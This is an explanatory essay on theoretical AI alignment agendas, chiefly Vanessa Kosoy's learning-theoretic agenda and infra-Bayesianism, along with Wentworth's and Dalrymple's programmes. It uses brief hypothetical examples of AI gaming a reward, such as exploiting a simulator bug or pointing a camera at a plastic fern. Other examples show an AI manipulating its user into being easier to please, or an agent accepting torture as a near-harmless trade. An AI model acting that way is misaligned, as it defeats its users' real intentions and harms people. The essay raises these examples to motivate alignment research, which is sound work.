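# Theoretical AI alignment agendas with a stated end point, and whether more time would complete them

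## What does it mean for an alignment agenda to have an end point?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues wanted AI agents that could still find surprising solutions but would not exploit a bug in a simulator to score well. Their example of a good surprise was AlphaGo's Move 37, a move in the board game Go that no human would have recommended and that changed the course of the game. The two kinds of behavior can look much alike during training because both are unexpected ways to get a high score. They differ in whether they achieve what the user wanted, which the score may not capture.

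An alignment agenda is a research programme with its own account of the alignment problem and how to solve it. Its end point is the result that the theorists behind it say would complete it. An agenda can also be open-ended, with researchers finding a fault in current models, reducing it, and looking for the next one. Three agendas with stated end points are the learning-theoretic agenda of the independent researcher Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth's natural abstractions programme, and the version of guaranteed safe AI that David Dalrymple designed for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder.

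### Why some researchers want theory

Developers mostly judge the safety of a model by testing it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes an evaluation as taking a finite set of prompts, sampling the model's answers and estimating how often they are unsafe. If the estimate is below some threshold, the developer releases the model. A failure in such a test is much more informative than a clean result. If 3,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no unsafe answers, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for prompts drawn the same way, and hostile users don't choose prompts at random. Users also build scaffolding, programs that call a model repeatedly and feed its outputs back in, and no evaluator can try every scaffold. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst outputs they can, but they can only test what they think of.

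A theorem can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, the sum of any two even numbers is even, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Dalrymple wants a similar result for AI, with a limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour that holds for every member of an infinite family of starting conditions.

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy made the related argument that a researcher who measures a pattern in today's systems without a theory of why it holds cannot foresee a sudden shift to a different pattern, and that developers may also switch to different algorithms. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives several ways a model could do well in training and then act unsafely: the inputs shift, an adversary picks the worst prompt, the reward was wrong, or human oversight fails.

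In the first version of *The Plan*, from 2021, Wentworth argued that engineers can improve a design by repeated trial only if they can recognise a step towards the goal, and that nobody working on alignment could do so yet. As a comparison, he said that improving the range of gliders will not get anyone to the Moon.

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, but if the AI system or its surroundings break those assumptions, it may not cover any case of interest. Kosoy accepts this, and in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) she compared the situation to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect somebody who uses a birthday as a password. She argues that a proof still makes the problem smaller, because researchers can concentrate their doubt on a written list of assumptions instead of having to trust a chain of informal steps.

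A reader raised a more basic objection in the comments under Kosoy's essay *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, asking why alignment should need rigorous proofs about its central problems when machine learning, psychology and most of computer science use mathematics without relying on such proofs. Deep learning supports the objection. Kosoy herself told Petillo that engineers found most of its working parts by trial and error and that no good theory explains why they work. Her reply is that people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors, and that nobody would survive the failures she worries about. This answers the objection only if a catastrophic failure could happen without a smaller, correctable one first. Even then, it is a reason to want a theory but isn't evidence that researchers can find one.

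### The vocabulary of Bayesian agents

Much of the theory treats an AI as an agent, meaning a system that builds a model of the world and uses it to plan towards goals. Four terms come up repeatedly in this work.

- A hypothesis is one account of how the environment behaves, detailed enough to give probabilities for what the agent will observe after each action.
- A prior is the set of weights that the agent gives its hypotheses before it has observed anything. Observations then move weight, by Bayes' rule, towards the hypotheses that predicted them better.
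- A utility function gives a number to each way that things could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes.
- A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action after every possible history of observations.

Suppose a greenhouse controller controls the watering of one unlabelled plant. The plant is either a desert species (prior 0.7), which dies if watered daily, or a fern (prior 0.3), which dies without daily water. Utility is 1 if the plant is alive after a month and 0 if it is dead, so the policy "never water" has an expected utility of 0.7. Now suppose that three dry days harm neither plant, and that by then a fern's leaves droop with probability 0.8 and a desert plant's with probability 0.2. The policy "wait three days, then water daily only if the leaves droop" has a higher expected utility of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the leaves do droop, the probability that the plant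 is a fern rises from 0.3 to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

This arithmetic does not make the controller aligned. If the designer had scored the greenness of the camera image, the best policy might be to point the camera at a plastic fern, and a more capable controller would be more likely to find that policy. Kosoy told Petillo that the risk became real to her when she saw the problem in these terms, because mathematically any utility function can be combined with any level of skill at pursuing it.

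Her agenda starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined from these same parts and that no computer could run. AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs, its prior gives more weight to shorter ones, and its policy maximises expected utility.

### Four kinds of end point

A proved theorem is probably the easiest end point to recognise. Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let researchers prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least support the claim with conjectures as well tested as those in cryptography. Her proposed criterion for alignment is that the AI maximises the user's expected utility, calculated using the user's own beliefs. Other mathematicians can check such a proof line by line, but no proof can establish that the criterion matches what people mean by alignment.

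A specified protocol is a procedure for building or running an AI, written precisely enough for other people to carry it out or attack it. One candidate is Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation (PSI), in which the AI would locate its user, infer the user's values and pursue them. In 2023 she described it as still informal, with an outline of what the AI should optimise but no algorithm for doing so. Writing a protocol and proving a theorem are separate achievements, since somebody could write a complete protocol without proving it safe, or prove a theorem about an agent that nobody could build.

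Wentworth's end point is closer to a concept that researchers understand well enough to use. *The Plan* (2023) gives an example from electronics. Engineers want to stop a device from leaking information about its internal signals by radio, and they design it so that the leak has zero correlation with those signals. But a leak with zero correlation can still carry information. If a signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leaked value is its square, the correlation is zero, yet a leaked 0 reveals the signal completely. The right measure is mutual information, which is zero only when the leak carries no information about the signal, so an adversary cannot get around it. Wentworth wants definitions this robust for agency and abstraction. He hopes researchers could use them to read an AI's internal concepts, pick out a good target among them, and point the AI's own planning process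 at it, a step he calls retargeting the search.

Dalrymple's programme is meant to end with a working demonstration that an AI system with quantitative safety guarantees can beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. The demonstration would cover at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

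| Agenda | Lead researcher | Start | Stated end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Vanessa Kosoy | 2018 | A general mathematical theory of agents, good enough to propose an alignment protocol and prove it aligned under explicit assumptions |
| Natural abstractions | John Wentworth | 2021 (first version of the plan; his work on abstraction began about two years earlier) | An understanding of agency and abstraction that lets people read an AI's concepts and retarget its search |
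| Guaranteed safe AI (ARIA's Safeguarded AI) | David Dalrymple | 2024 (first version of the programme thesis) | A demonstration, in at least one narrow domain, of AI that has quantitative safety guarantees and outperforms existing operations |

### Milestones and deadlines

A milestone is an intermediate result that the end point requires and that an outsider could check. Wentworth hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that structures inside a trained system tend to correspond to natural abstractions in its environment, which are summaries of the world that many different minds would arrive at. The theorem would be a milestone rather than the end point, since he calls it a medium-term goal and lists further problems to solve after it, including corrigibility, the property that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down.

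His work on natural latents, a mathematical definition he uses to study such abstractions, is a smaller example. In the 2024 update of *The Plan* he wrote that natural latents had "basically solved" the trouble his earlier mathematics had with approximation. He then turned to the theory-practice gap, the work needed to turn a proved result into a method that works on real AI systems. Solving the approximation problem is, by itself, little evidence of how many problems remained.

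A deadline is the date by which a solution has to exist, and it is set by events outside the research, usually somebody building an AI dangerous enough to need one. The 2021 plan contains three figures that are easy to mix up. Wentworth's median of 10 to 15 years was a guess at when artificial general intelligence would arrive, so it is a deadline. He forecast that the research would take about five years to reach a workable paradigm, based on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a gut feeling. The third figure is the point at which he would give up on deeper understanding and build something from whatever he knew, which was when the deadline was 18 to 24 months away. He has kept roughly to that policy, and in the 2025 update of *The Plan* he still intended to stay on foundational questions until very late.

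The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on these questions before most others, argued in its technical agenda that answers to them would help whether smarter-than-human systems came in ten years or in a hundred. That is a fair argument for the value of the answers, but it leaves open whether they would be found before such systems are built.

### What a pause would buy

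A pause is an enforced halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, for years or decades. It gives alignment researchers more time but does not itself advance their research. Kosoy told Petillo that policies that delay dangerous AI gain time, "and then the question is: buying us time for what?"

Her own answer is the plan she favours in *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, which is to stop as much outside work on AI capabilities as possible and develop the theory of agents until it supports alignment protocols with high confidence. Researchers would then test the theory in ways that do little harm if it is wrong, and return to the mathematics if the tests fail. After that, they would run more ambitious tests until it is safe to deploy an AI that can defend against dangerous ones. She wrote that the theoretical step still had a long way to go.

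The commenter who doubted the mathematics also pointed out, against this plan, that taking longer and relying on proofs are separate choices. A pause could just as well give time to experimental work. It could also help people with no alignment agenda. Kosoy describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI's line of work, as wanting to use a halt to develop smarter humans and leave the problem to them. So the value of a pause does not depend on theory alone, but it does depend on some line of work being able to produce a solution given more years.

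An agenda's length also matters politically. In a simple game-theoretic model in Dalrymple's thesis, rival AI developers have reason to cooperate on a slow, safe route only if it is short enough and yields enough value along the way. He put the limits at under 15 years and more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. If an agenda's researchers cannot say how much work remains, negotiators cannot tell whether it meets the time limit.

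### Four tests

How much an agenda could do with extra time depends on four questions.

1. Could an outsider tell that researchers had reached the end point? A comparison with existing grid operations gives outsiders something to measure. A claim to have understood agency gives them much less, and Wentworth wrote in 2021 that he did not expect his likeliest paths to look plausible to other people yet. It also matters whether the end point stays put. His 2021 plan ended in "ambitious value learning", an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them; by 2023 the last step was to retarget the search.

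2. Do researchers know the remaining steps? Kosoy's 2023 overview sets out five key problems and eighteen numbered directions for attacking them. She says that many of these are ready for people to work on in parallel, against the view of Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, that adding people to one alignment programme does not help much. Wentworth's plans have an ellipsis before the final step, "profit". That is a joke, but a fairly candid one.

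3. How many of the steps have they finished, and at what rate? Kosoy judged in 2023 that progress per hour of work had been pretty good and that most of the work was still ahead. Both can be true, and this is her own assessment. A programme that completes a twentieth of a fixed list each year needs twenty years. If each solved problem exposes another of the same size, no length of pause is enough. The unit matters too, because a pause adds years, while Kosoy told Petillo that the main bottleneck was the number of theorists.

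4. Would completion yield an aligned AI? Kosoy considers the case for a theory of agents much stronger than the case for PSI in particular, so her theory could succeed while her protocol failed. Some researchers also argue that an AI's capabilities may generalise further than its alignment does, in which case a result about weaker systems might not carry over to stronger ones. For ARIA's programme the distance is plain from the end point itself. A certified controller could run an electricity grid well, and people would still have to work out how to write down what counts as harm for an AI that acts across a whole economy.

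## How is the learning-theoretic agenda meant to end in an aligned AI?

Kosoy plans to build a mathematical theory of agents, then use it to design an AI and prove that the design learns its user's values and acts on them. She set out the agenda in 2018 and updated it in 2023 in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, keeping its spirit but adding new results and shifting some priorities. The update lists five problems with AIXI, the idealised agent she starts from. She wants fairly good solutions to all five before anyone puts much work into the AI design.

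She argues against skipping any of them. If nobody understands some aspect of agency, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and an AI with it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers are likely to miss it when they don't understand part of the system. If she is right, researchers can't drop a problem just because it looks remote from safety, which makes the agenda long.

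### The five problems

Problem 1 is computational resource constraints. No computer can run AIXI, so a theorem about it would not cover any AI that people could build. One could limit the running time of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses, but the resulting agents usually still need far too much computation. Small Markov decision processes are at the other extreme. In these models, the world is always in one of a short list of states, and each action leads to a new state with fixed probabilities. Algorithms can quickly learn to act well in these models, as long as every mistake is reversible. But real environments have far more states, since even a hundred objects that can each be in ten states give 10^100 combinations.

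Kosoy wants a prior that is rich enough to describe the real world, favours simple hypotheses, and allows a computer to find a good policy for each hypothesis in reasonable time. Most of her candidates are languages for building large models out of small parts. She also thinks deep learning may already rely on such a prior, although nobody can yet write it down. She gives deep learning theory lower priority, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable.

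Problem 2 is the lack of frequentist guarantees. AIXI does well on average over all the worlds in its prior, but that guarantees little about how it does in the particular world it is in. Learning theorists usually ask for a proof that a learner ends up doing nearly as well as possible in every environment of some class. For agents that learn from rewards, this is usually a regret bound, a limit on how much worse the learner does than the best policy it could have followed. An alignment proof needs something similar, because an AI that learns its user's values too slowly is no use to the user.

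One obstacle to such guarantees is traps, which are changes that the agent cannot undo. Suppose an AI must press one of two buttons and can never choose again. One button gives a reward of 1 every day and the other gives nothing, but the AI doesn't know which is which. If it presses A with probability p, it loses an average of 1 − p per day if A is the good button and p per day if B is. Whatever p is, at least one of these losses is half or more of the available reward, forever. The AI can't avoid this by first finding out which button is good, because it would have to press one to learn that. Theorists usually assume that there are no traps, but the real world has them. One of Kosoy's directions is to start the agent with a few actions that it knows to be safe and let it discover more safe actions by trying the ones it knows. The theorem would then compare the agent with the best policy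 it could have discovered safely.

Passwords make it hard to bound a learner's regret even when every mistake is reversible. For example, a terminal might give a reward only when the AI types the right string of 40 binary digits, and make it start again after a wrong one. This environment has a short description, and somebody who knew the password could reach the reward in 40 keystrokes, but a learner has to search about a trillion strings. A regret bound therefore can't depend only on how simple an environment is and how easy it is to get around in. Kosoy proposes treating the password as pure chance, so that failing to guess it doesn't count against the learner. In 2023 she hoped for a bound of this kind but had not proved one.

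The remaining obstacle for a single agent is non-realizability, where the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses. Any real agent would normally be in this situation, because its hypotheses have to be simple enough to compute with and the world contains other agents as complicated as itself. Kosoy gave an example in *14*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP (Filan, 2022). An agent sees one bit a day. On even days the bits follow a rule that is among its hypotheses, but on odd days they follow a pattern that none of its hypotheses fits. Bayesian updating can fail even on the even days, because a hypothesis with the right rule for those days can keep losing weight for its bad predictions on odd days. Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, in which the agent holds a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them. It can then make definite predictions for even days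 without committing to any for odd days.

Problem 3, value ontology, makes it hard even to state the theorem. AIXI's utility depends only on what it observes, while people care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. Two agents with different senses would also have utility functions defined over different things. Until theorists find a common domain for those functions, "the AI wants what the user wants" has no exact meaning.

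Problem 4 is Cartesian privilege. AIXI is modelled as separate from the world, and it expresses every hypothesis in terms of its own inputs and outputs. Physicists call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are simple, but the same theory would be extremely complicated as a rule for the colour of each pixel in a camera. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an AI with a towel over its camera. The AI could seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black, because that event is very short to describe in terms of its own inputs. A physicist would dismiss the idea. A proof about what an AI will come to believe has to rule out beliefs like this.

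Problem 5, descriptive agent theory, is about recognising agents and working out what they want. An AI that learns values from people needs this because people are not ideal agents. But any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, since one can always be defined to reward exactly that behaviour. If a chess player loses her queen by mistake, her move is also consistent with wanting to lose her queen in that position. Armstrong and Mindermann argued on such grounds that inferring a utility function from behaviour alone is essentially impossible.

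Kosoy disagrees, and proposes a score called ADAM (algorithmic descriptive agency measure). It rates every way of interpreting a policy as the pursuit of some utility function under some prior. An interpretation gains points if the policy pursues that utility well, and loses points for every bit needed to describe it. The chess player's strange goal scores badly because describing it takes about as many bits as describing her whole behaviour.

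The best interpretation also has to be more or less unique, or the AI could settle on the wrong values. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions are equivalent in a certain local sense if the same policy is ideal for both. She later added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

### Finding an agent inside the world

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel proposed replacing AIXI's agent-centred hypotheses with ones that describe the universe without giving the agent a special place. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. The agent then has to work out where it is in this universe.

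It does so with an operation called the bridge transform, which determines which programs the universe is running. For a program that outputs 0 or 1, the transform compares what the hypothesis predicts about the physical world if the output is 0 with what it predicts if the output is 1. If the predictions are identical, nothing physical depends on the program, and there is no reason to think the universe runs it. If the predictions have nothing in common, the universe certainly runs the program. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the universe runs it.

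The agent can apply this test to itself because it knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares what would happen if its code raised the left hand on seeing a red room with what would happen if the code raised the right hand. If the universe would look different in the two cases, then the code is running somewhere with a red room as its input, so the agent doesn't need to be told which camera is its own.

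In this theory, an agent's values are also about computations, meaning which programs run and what they output. That helps with Problem 3, because all such agents have utility functions over the same domain. But it also commits them to valuing a simulation of a thing as highly as the thing itself. Kosoy accepted this when Filan asked about it, and said that people might find it either objectionable or liberating.

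### Physicalist Superimitation, step by step

PSI, since renamed Computational Superimitation, uses these tools to build an AI that pursues its user's goals much better than the user can. The procedure runs through every hypothesis in the AI's prior.

| Step | Main assumption | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find all the agents in the hypothetical universe | There is a fact about which programs the universe runs, and ADAM can tell agents from other programs | The bridge transform has a definition and ADAM a tentative one; the detector that would combine them is a proposal |
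| 2. Find the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one | Early on, no other agent interacts with the AI as closely as the user does | Informal; it relies on a notion of causality that Kosoy expects the theory to supply |
| 3. Infer the user's utility function | A person is close enough to an agent with one utility function, and the person's policy reveals it | Open; the uniqueness conjecture failed as stated |
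| 4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility, counting in each hypothesis the utility of the user found there | Some practical algorithm can approximate this choice | Kosoy has stated the objective in words; the algorithm is missing |

Step 1 exists because engineers would have trouble pointing an AI at a person by hand. If they attached sensors to the person's muscles, the AI might learn to care about the sensors. It is also unclear whether a person's inputs and outputs are at the retina and the muscles, at the surface of the brain, or somewhere further in. Under PSI the AI looks for the program that is the person, which determines what the person would do even in situations that never come up. Kosoy wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that she does not know how this would turn out for actual humans. She would like to combine the theory with brain science once the theory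 is much more mature.

For step 2, Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person. The person can read everything it writes on a terminal, and it can watch the person through a camera. The two affect each other quickly and constantly, which identifies this person as the user. The designers would have to make sure nothing else in the room counts as an agent. She compares the danger to *The Fly*, in which a teleporter merges a scientist with an insect.

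The AI takes its goals only from the user as they were before it began to influence them. Otherwise it could do better by its own standard by changing the user into someone easier to please.

Kosoy points out a tension in step 3. She expects to recover a utility function more or less perfectly only from a nearly ideal agent, but such an agent leaves an AI nothing to improve. For a less ideal agent, errors in the inferred values might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them more skilfully. Her best idea is to give the AI the person's goals and more computing power. This seems reasonable for the chess player, who would find better moves if she could think for longer. Its meaning is less clear for someone whose wishes conflict or change over the years.

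Kosoy responds to the common objection that humans don't have utility functions by arguing that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" only makes sense if we already treat ourselves as having more or less well-defined values. This is a good reply to someone who denies that people have values, but it does not show that those values fit into a single utility function. She allows for this by studying the simplest model first and extending it if it turns out to be inadequate, for instance because a person is better described as several agents.

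Step 4 also needs a rule for combining the preferences of possible users, since different hypotheses can contain different users. The simplest version averages the users' utilities, weighting each by the prior probability of its hypothesis. Kosoy suspects this is not the best rule. In an alternative version, the AI also infers each possible user's beliefs, then chooses a compromise among the users by Nash bargaining, a standard formula from game theory.

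### What the proof would have to show

Kosoy's criterion for alignment refers to the user's beliefs as well as their utility function. Beliefs matter because an AI with good values can still do terrible things if it believes something the user never would.

Her main example comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An AI that will be very influential might conclude that it is probably inside a simulation, because somebody would have a reason to simulate such an important mind. Its user, who is less important, would have less reason to conclude this. The AI might then act on its theory about the simulators, with results the user would consider catastrophic.

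PSI relies on the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture to protect against this. The conjecture holds that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Kosoy supports it with the same simulation example. Anyone who simulates the AI convincingly must also simulate the user it is watching. A physicalist user would count that simulation as a place where they might be, so the user and the AI would give similar credence to being in a simulation. Kosoy doubts that a crude copy of the user would be enough to fool the AI, because the copy would have to pass for the real person under the AI's close observation. If crude copies did turn out to be a problem, she would widen the agent detector to accept them.

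The conjecture is informal, and it covers the user only if the user is a physicalist agent, which she says is unclear. It also requires the priors to be similar. A small difference would not matter if the AI could recover from every mistake, but it can matter when there are traps, so an unsolved part of Problem 2 also affects this conjecture. She suggests that PSI might have to make more use of the prior it infers for the user.

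### The monotonicity principle

Under the original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a physicalist agent could never prefer that a program not run. Kosoy described this to Filan as the most controversial thing about the framework.

This follows from how the bridge transform works. An agent using it can never be certain that a program is not running, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal that program running at a smaller scale. An agent that plans for the worst case will act as if every program it dislikes is already running, so it sees no point in preventing any of them.

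*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* shows how bad this could be. In its example, an agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a new person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes that the parts of the universe it hasn't observed, such as the insides of quarks, already contain countless copies of this same torture. If one more copy of an identical experience adds very little harm, the agent counts the new torture as almost harmless. It doesn't assume that the quarks are also full of children eating ice cream, because it plans for the worst case, so it accepts the trade. The essay attributes this to worst-case planning in general, and argues that the problem arises whenever the badness of identical copies grows more slowly than their number.

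Kosoy replied in the comments that worst-case planning leads to the principle only if the agent also allows that anything might be simulated somewhere. Physicalism makes that assumption because the assumption gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when their descriptions become more detailed. She conjectured, but did not know, that learning would need those properties. She added that she was not proposing to build an AI on these philosophical assumptions as they stood, and that there were other approaches, such as an AI whose hypotheses give the user the privileged position.

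This answers the objection to worst-case planning in general, but PSI depends on physicalism, which does make the extra assumption. Kosoy had also tentatively suggested that PSI would do little harm in practice because it would have no strong incentive to run computations that its user dislikes. The ice cream is meant to be such an incentive, although a small one.

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), with mathematics by Kosoy, offers a repair. Its new bridge transform starts with every account of which programs are running that fits a hypothesis. Roughly, it keeps only the accounts that would stop fitting if any running program were removed. The agent can now believe that a program isn't running and prefer to keep it that way.

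This has a drawback, which Ogren mentions in a footnote. If the agent starts with no idea how computations and physics are connected, the new transform leaves it confident that they are not connected at all. When the agent later narrows its beliefs, possibilities it had excluded can reappear. Narrowing beliefs should only remove possibilities, so this may be a sign that the definition is not yet right. Ogren would like a short list of reasonable properties that only one bridge transform can satisfy.

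With monotonicity dealt with, he considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap in physicalism. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that the original article proved no bounds on a physicalist agent's losses, though she thought some very simple ones could be proved. Three years later, Ogren still listed finding a workable definition of regret for such agents and proving a bound as future work.

### Stages, checks and dates

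If PSI is the right approach, Kosoy expects its design to go through several stages after the five problems. Researchers would replace the informal version with a toy model that has exact mathematics but completely unrealistic assumptions, then gradually make it more realistic. She would call the model semi-realistic once people could conceivably build it in a utopian scenario, such as one where all capabilities research stopped and they had 100 years to bootstrap the AI. The design would then need facts from other sciences. In the last stage, engineering, the builders would at best verify the actual code against the theorem, and at worst use an algorithm only loosely based on the model and argue that the differences don't matter.

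An outsider could check much of this, because Kosoy states many of her targets precisely enough that they can be shown to be wrong. One of them, the uniqueness conjecture, turned out to be wrong. The end point is harder to judge, because people could disagree about whether solutions to the five problems are "fairly good", and an argument that an AI is close enough to its mathematical model is not a proof that others can check line by line. There may also be few outsiders willing to try. Filan told Kosoy that a lot of people seemed to be putting off reading her posts because of the mathematics.

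The agenda's next steps are fairly well defined. A newcomer can pick up a problem, such as finding a regret bound for a particular kind of environment, and know what would count as solving it. But the list of remaining steps is incomplete. Kosoy expects that other problems may appear alongside the five, and that researchers will have to merge whichever directions succeed into one theory. The directions also change. In a later review of her essay, the approach to interactions between agents that she found most promising was newer than the essay. She does not expect to begin describing the algorithm that would carry out PSI until the foundations are much further along.

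She has given no date for completing the agenda. She ended the 2023 essay by saying that she would see everyone in 2028, with a footnote that reads "I hope...", but this was more a sign-off than a forecast. In the same essay she was fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution but found it much harder to say whether the solution would come in time. Later that year she told Petillo that AI capable of posing an existential risk was probably still "multiple decades" away, which is an estimate of how long she has to finish the work rather than how long it will take.

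Her clearest forecast about theory is in an online comment from the early 2020s, where she expected "pretty good theory in a decade, more likely than not", which means by the early 2030s. She meant a theory of deep learning, so the forecast bears mainly on Problem 1. In the same comment she wrote that she had "a concrete pathway" to a theory of rational agents, but she did not say how long it would take.

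## What has the learning-theoretic agenda proved since 2018?

Most of the agenda's theorems are about non-realizability, the part of Problem 2 where none of the agent's hypotheses describes the world completely. Kosoy and her collaborators have proved that an agent can still learn to act well in a few simple settings of this kind, and in 2026 they found one where a computer can do the learning quickly. They have not solved any of the five problems.

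### Planning for the worst case

An ordinary Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution over what might happen. In the simplest form of infra-Bayesianism, the agent has a credal set K instead, which is a set of distributions. K has to be convex, meaning that if it contains two distributions it also contains every mixture of them, and closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. For each action, the agent calculates the expected utility under every distribution in K and keeps the lowest result. It then picks the action whose lowest result is highest:

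best action = the a that maximises min over P in K of E_P[U(a)]

Daniel Ellsberg's urn, from 1961, is the standard example. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a winning bet pays 1. If p is the share of black balls, K contains one distribution for each p from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Expected payoff | Worst case over K |
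|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | p | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − p | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent prefers red to black, but it also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Many people make the same two choices. No single probability distribution justifies both, because if red is more likely than black, then "red or yellow" is also more likely than "black or yellow". Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already derived the worst-case rule from natural axioms about preferences.

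### What infradistributions add

Credal sets cause trouble when the agent learns something. Suppose the dealer pays 1 if the ball is yellow, whatever the agent does. If the ball isn't yellow, the dealer says so and lets the agent bet on red or black. Before any announcement, the agent plans to bet on black, because that plan amounts to a bet on "black or yellow", with a worst case of 2/3, while planning to bet on red has a worst case of only 1/3.

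Now the dealer announces that the ball isn't yellow. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in K, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3. The worst cases are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent drops its plan and bets on red. It knew in advance it might hear this announcement, so its later choice is inconsistent with its plan.

An infradistribution prevents this by tracking value as well as probability. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a finite version, which is a set of pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale and b is a fixed amount of value. Under each pair, a payoff f has value λE_μ[f] + b, and the agent uses the lowest value over all the pairs. A credal set is the special case where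 λ is always 1 and b is always 0. After an observation, the agent removes the outcomes it has ruled out but adds to b the value they would have given.

In the urn, each distribution now leaves a weight of 1/3 on red, a weight of p on black, and an offset of 2/3 − p for the yellow balls. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + 2/3 − p, which is at worst 1/3. A bet on black is worth p + 2/3 − p, which is always 2/3, so the agent sticks to its plan. The drawback is that beliefs can no longer be cleanly separated from goals, so two agents that see the same evidence but want different things can end up with different beliefs.

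This update rule is equivalent to an older one, also by Gilboa and Schmeidler, as Kosoy acknowledged in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She and Alex Appel gave the rule a different mathematical form and built a theory of learning on it.

### Regret when the rules are incomplete

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the environment undescribed. It assigns each action a credal set of probability distributions, and an imagined adversary may choose any distribution from that set, changing its choice every round. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but the robot can only narrow down what the people around it will do.

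The value of a hypothesis h is the reward per round that an agent who knew h could guarantee:

V_h = max over actions x of min over P in h(x) of E_P[reward]

A learner's regret after T rounds is its expected shortfall against that guarantee, where V* is the value of the true hypothesis:

R_T = T·V* − E[total reward over T rounds]

Suppose an agent bets each round on the colour of a ball drawn from a fresh urn. It knows that one colour always makes up exactly half the balls, but not which colour. Somebody fills the rest of the urn after seeing the bet. An agent that knew the colour could win half of its bets on average, so V* is 1/2. A learner that expects 4,900 wins in 10,000 rounds has a regret of 100. If regret grows in proportion to √T, playing 100 times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to a tenth.

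The learner might never find out which colour is fixed. If half the balls are always red, but the person filling the urn keeps making the other half black, the learner does no worse by betting on black than on red.

Several incomplete hypotheses can be true at once, which makes planning for the worst case less pessimistic than it sounds. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret against all of them must do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the adversary does less harm than it could, and some hypothesis captures this, the learner ends up taking advantage of it. The bound is weak when every true hypothesis rules out very little, because V* may then be close to zero and a learner can meet the bound while doing badly.

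Researchers more often measure a learner's regret against the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoided this benchmark because, in some adversarial environments, that regret grows exponentially with episode length.

Regret bounds are the agenda's main measure of progress because Kosoy defines an agent as having learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. We can therefore use a regret bound to determine which facts an agent can learn and how long it needs to learn them.

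### From definitions to bandits, 2020 to 2024

Appel and Kosoy began publishing a series of posts on infra-Bayesianism in 2020. The early results mostly established what infra-Bayesian beliefs are and how an agent should update them. They also covered Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box holding $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the transparent one. Standard learning theory has trouble here because the contents depend on the agent's policy and not just its action, but infra-Bayesian hypotheses can represent such cases. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she did not see how to get this result, or infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), from rival approaches to non-realizability.

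Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem contains the first substantial regret analysis. It deals with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option, called an arm, and sees the reward. In an ordinary linear bandit, the expected reward is a linear function of the arm's features. With D features, the best possible regret over T rounds is about D√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

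*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced a version of the bandit problem in which each arm has an unknown credal set of outcomes. The learner doesn't know the linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy, and an adversary decides everything the equations leave open. Kosoy's algorithm acts on the most favourable hypothesis that is still consistent with its evidence. Either that hypothesis is accurate and the learner does well, or the learner gets evidence against it.

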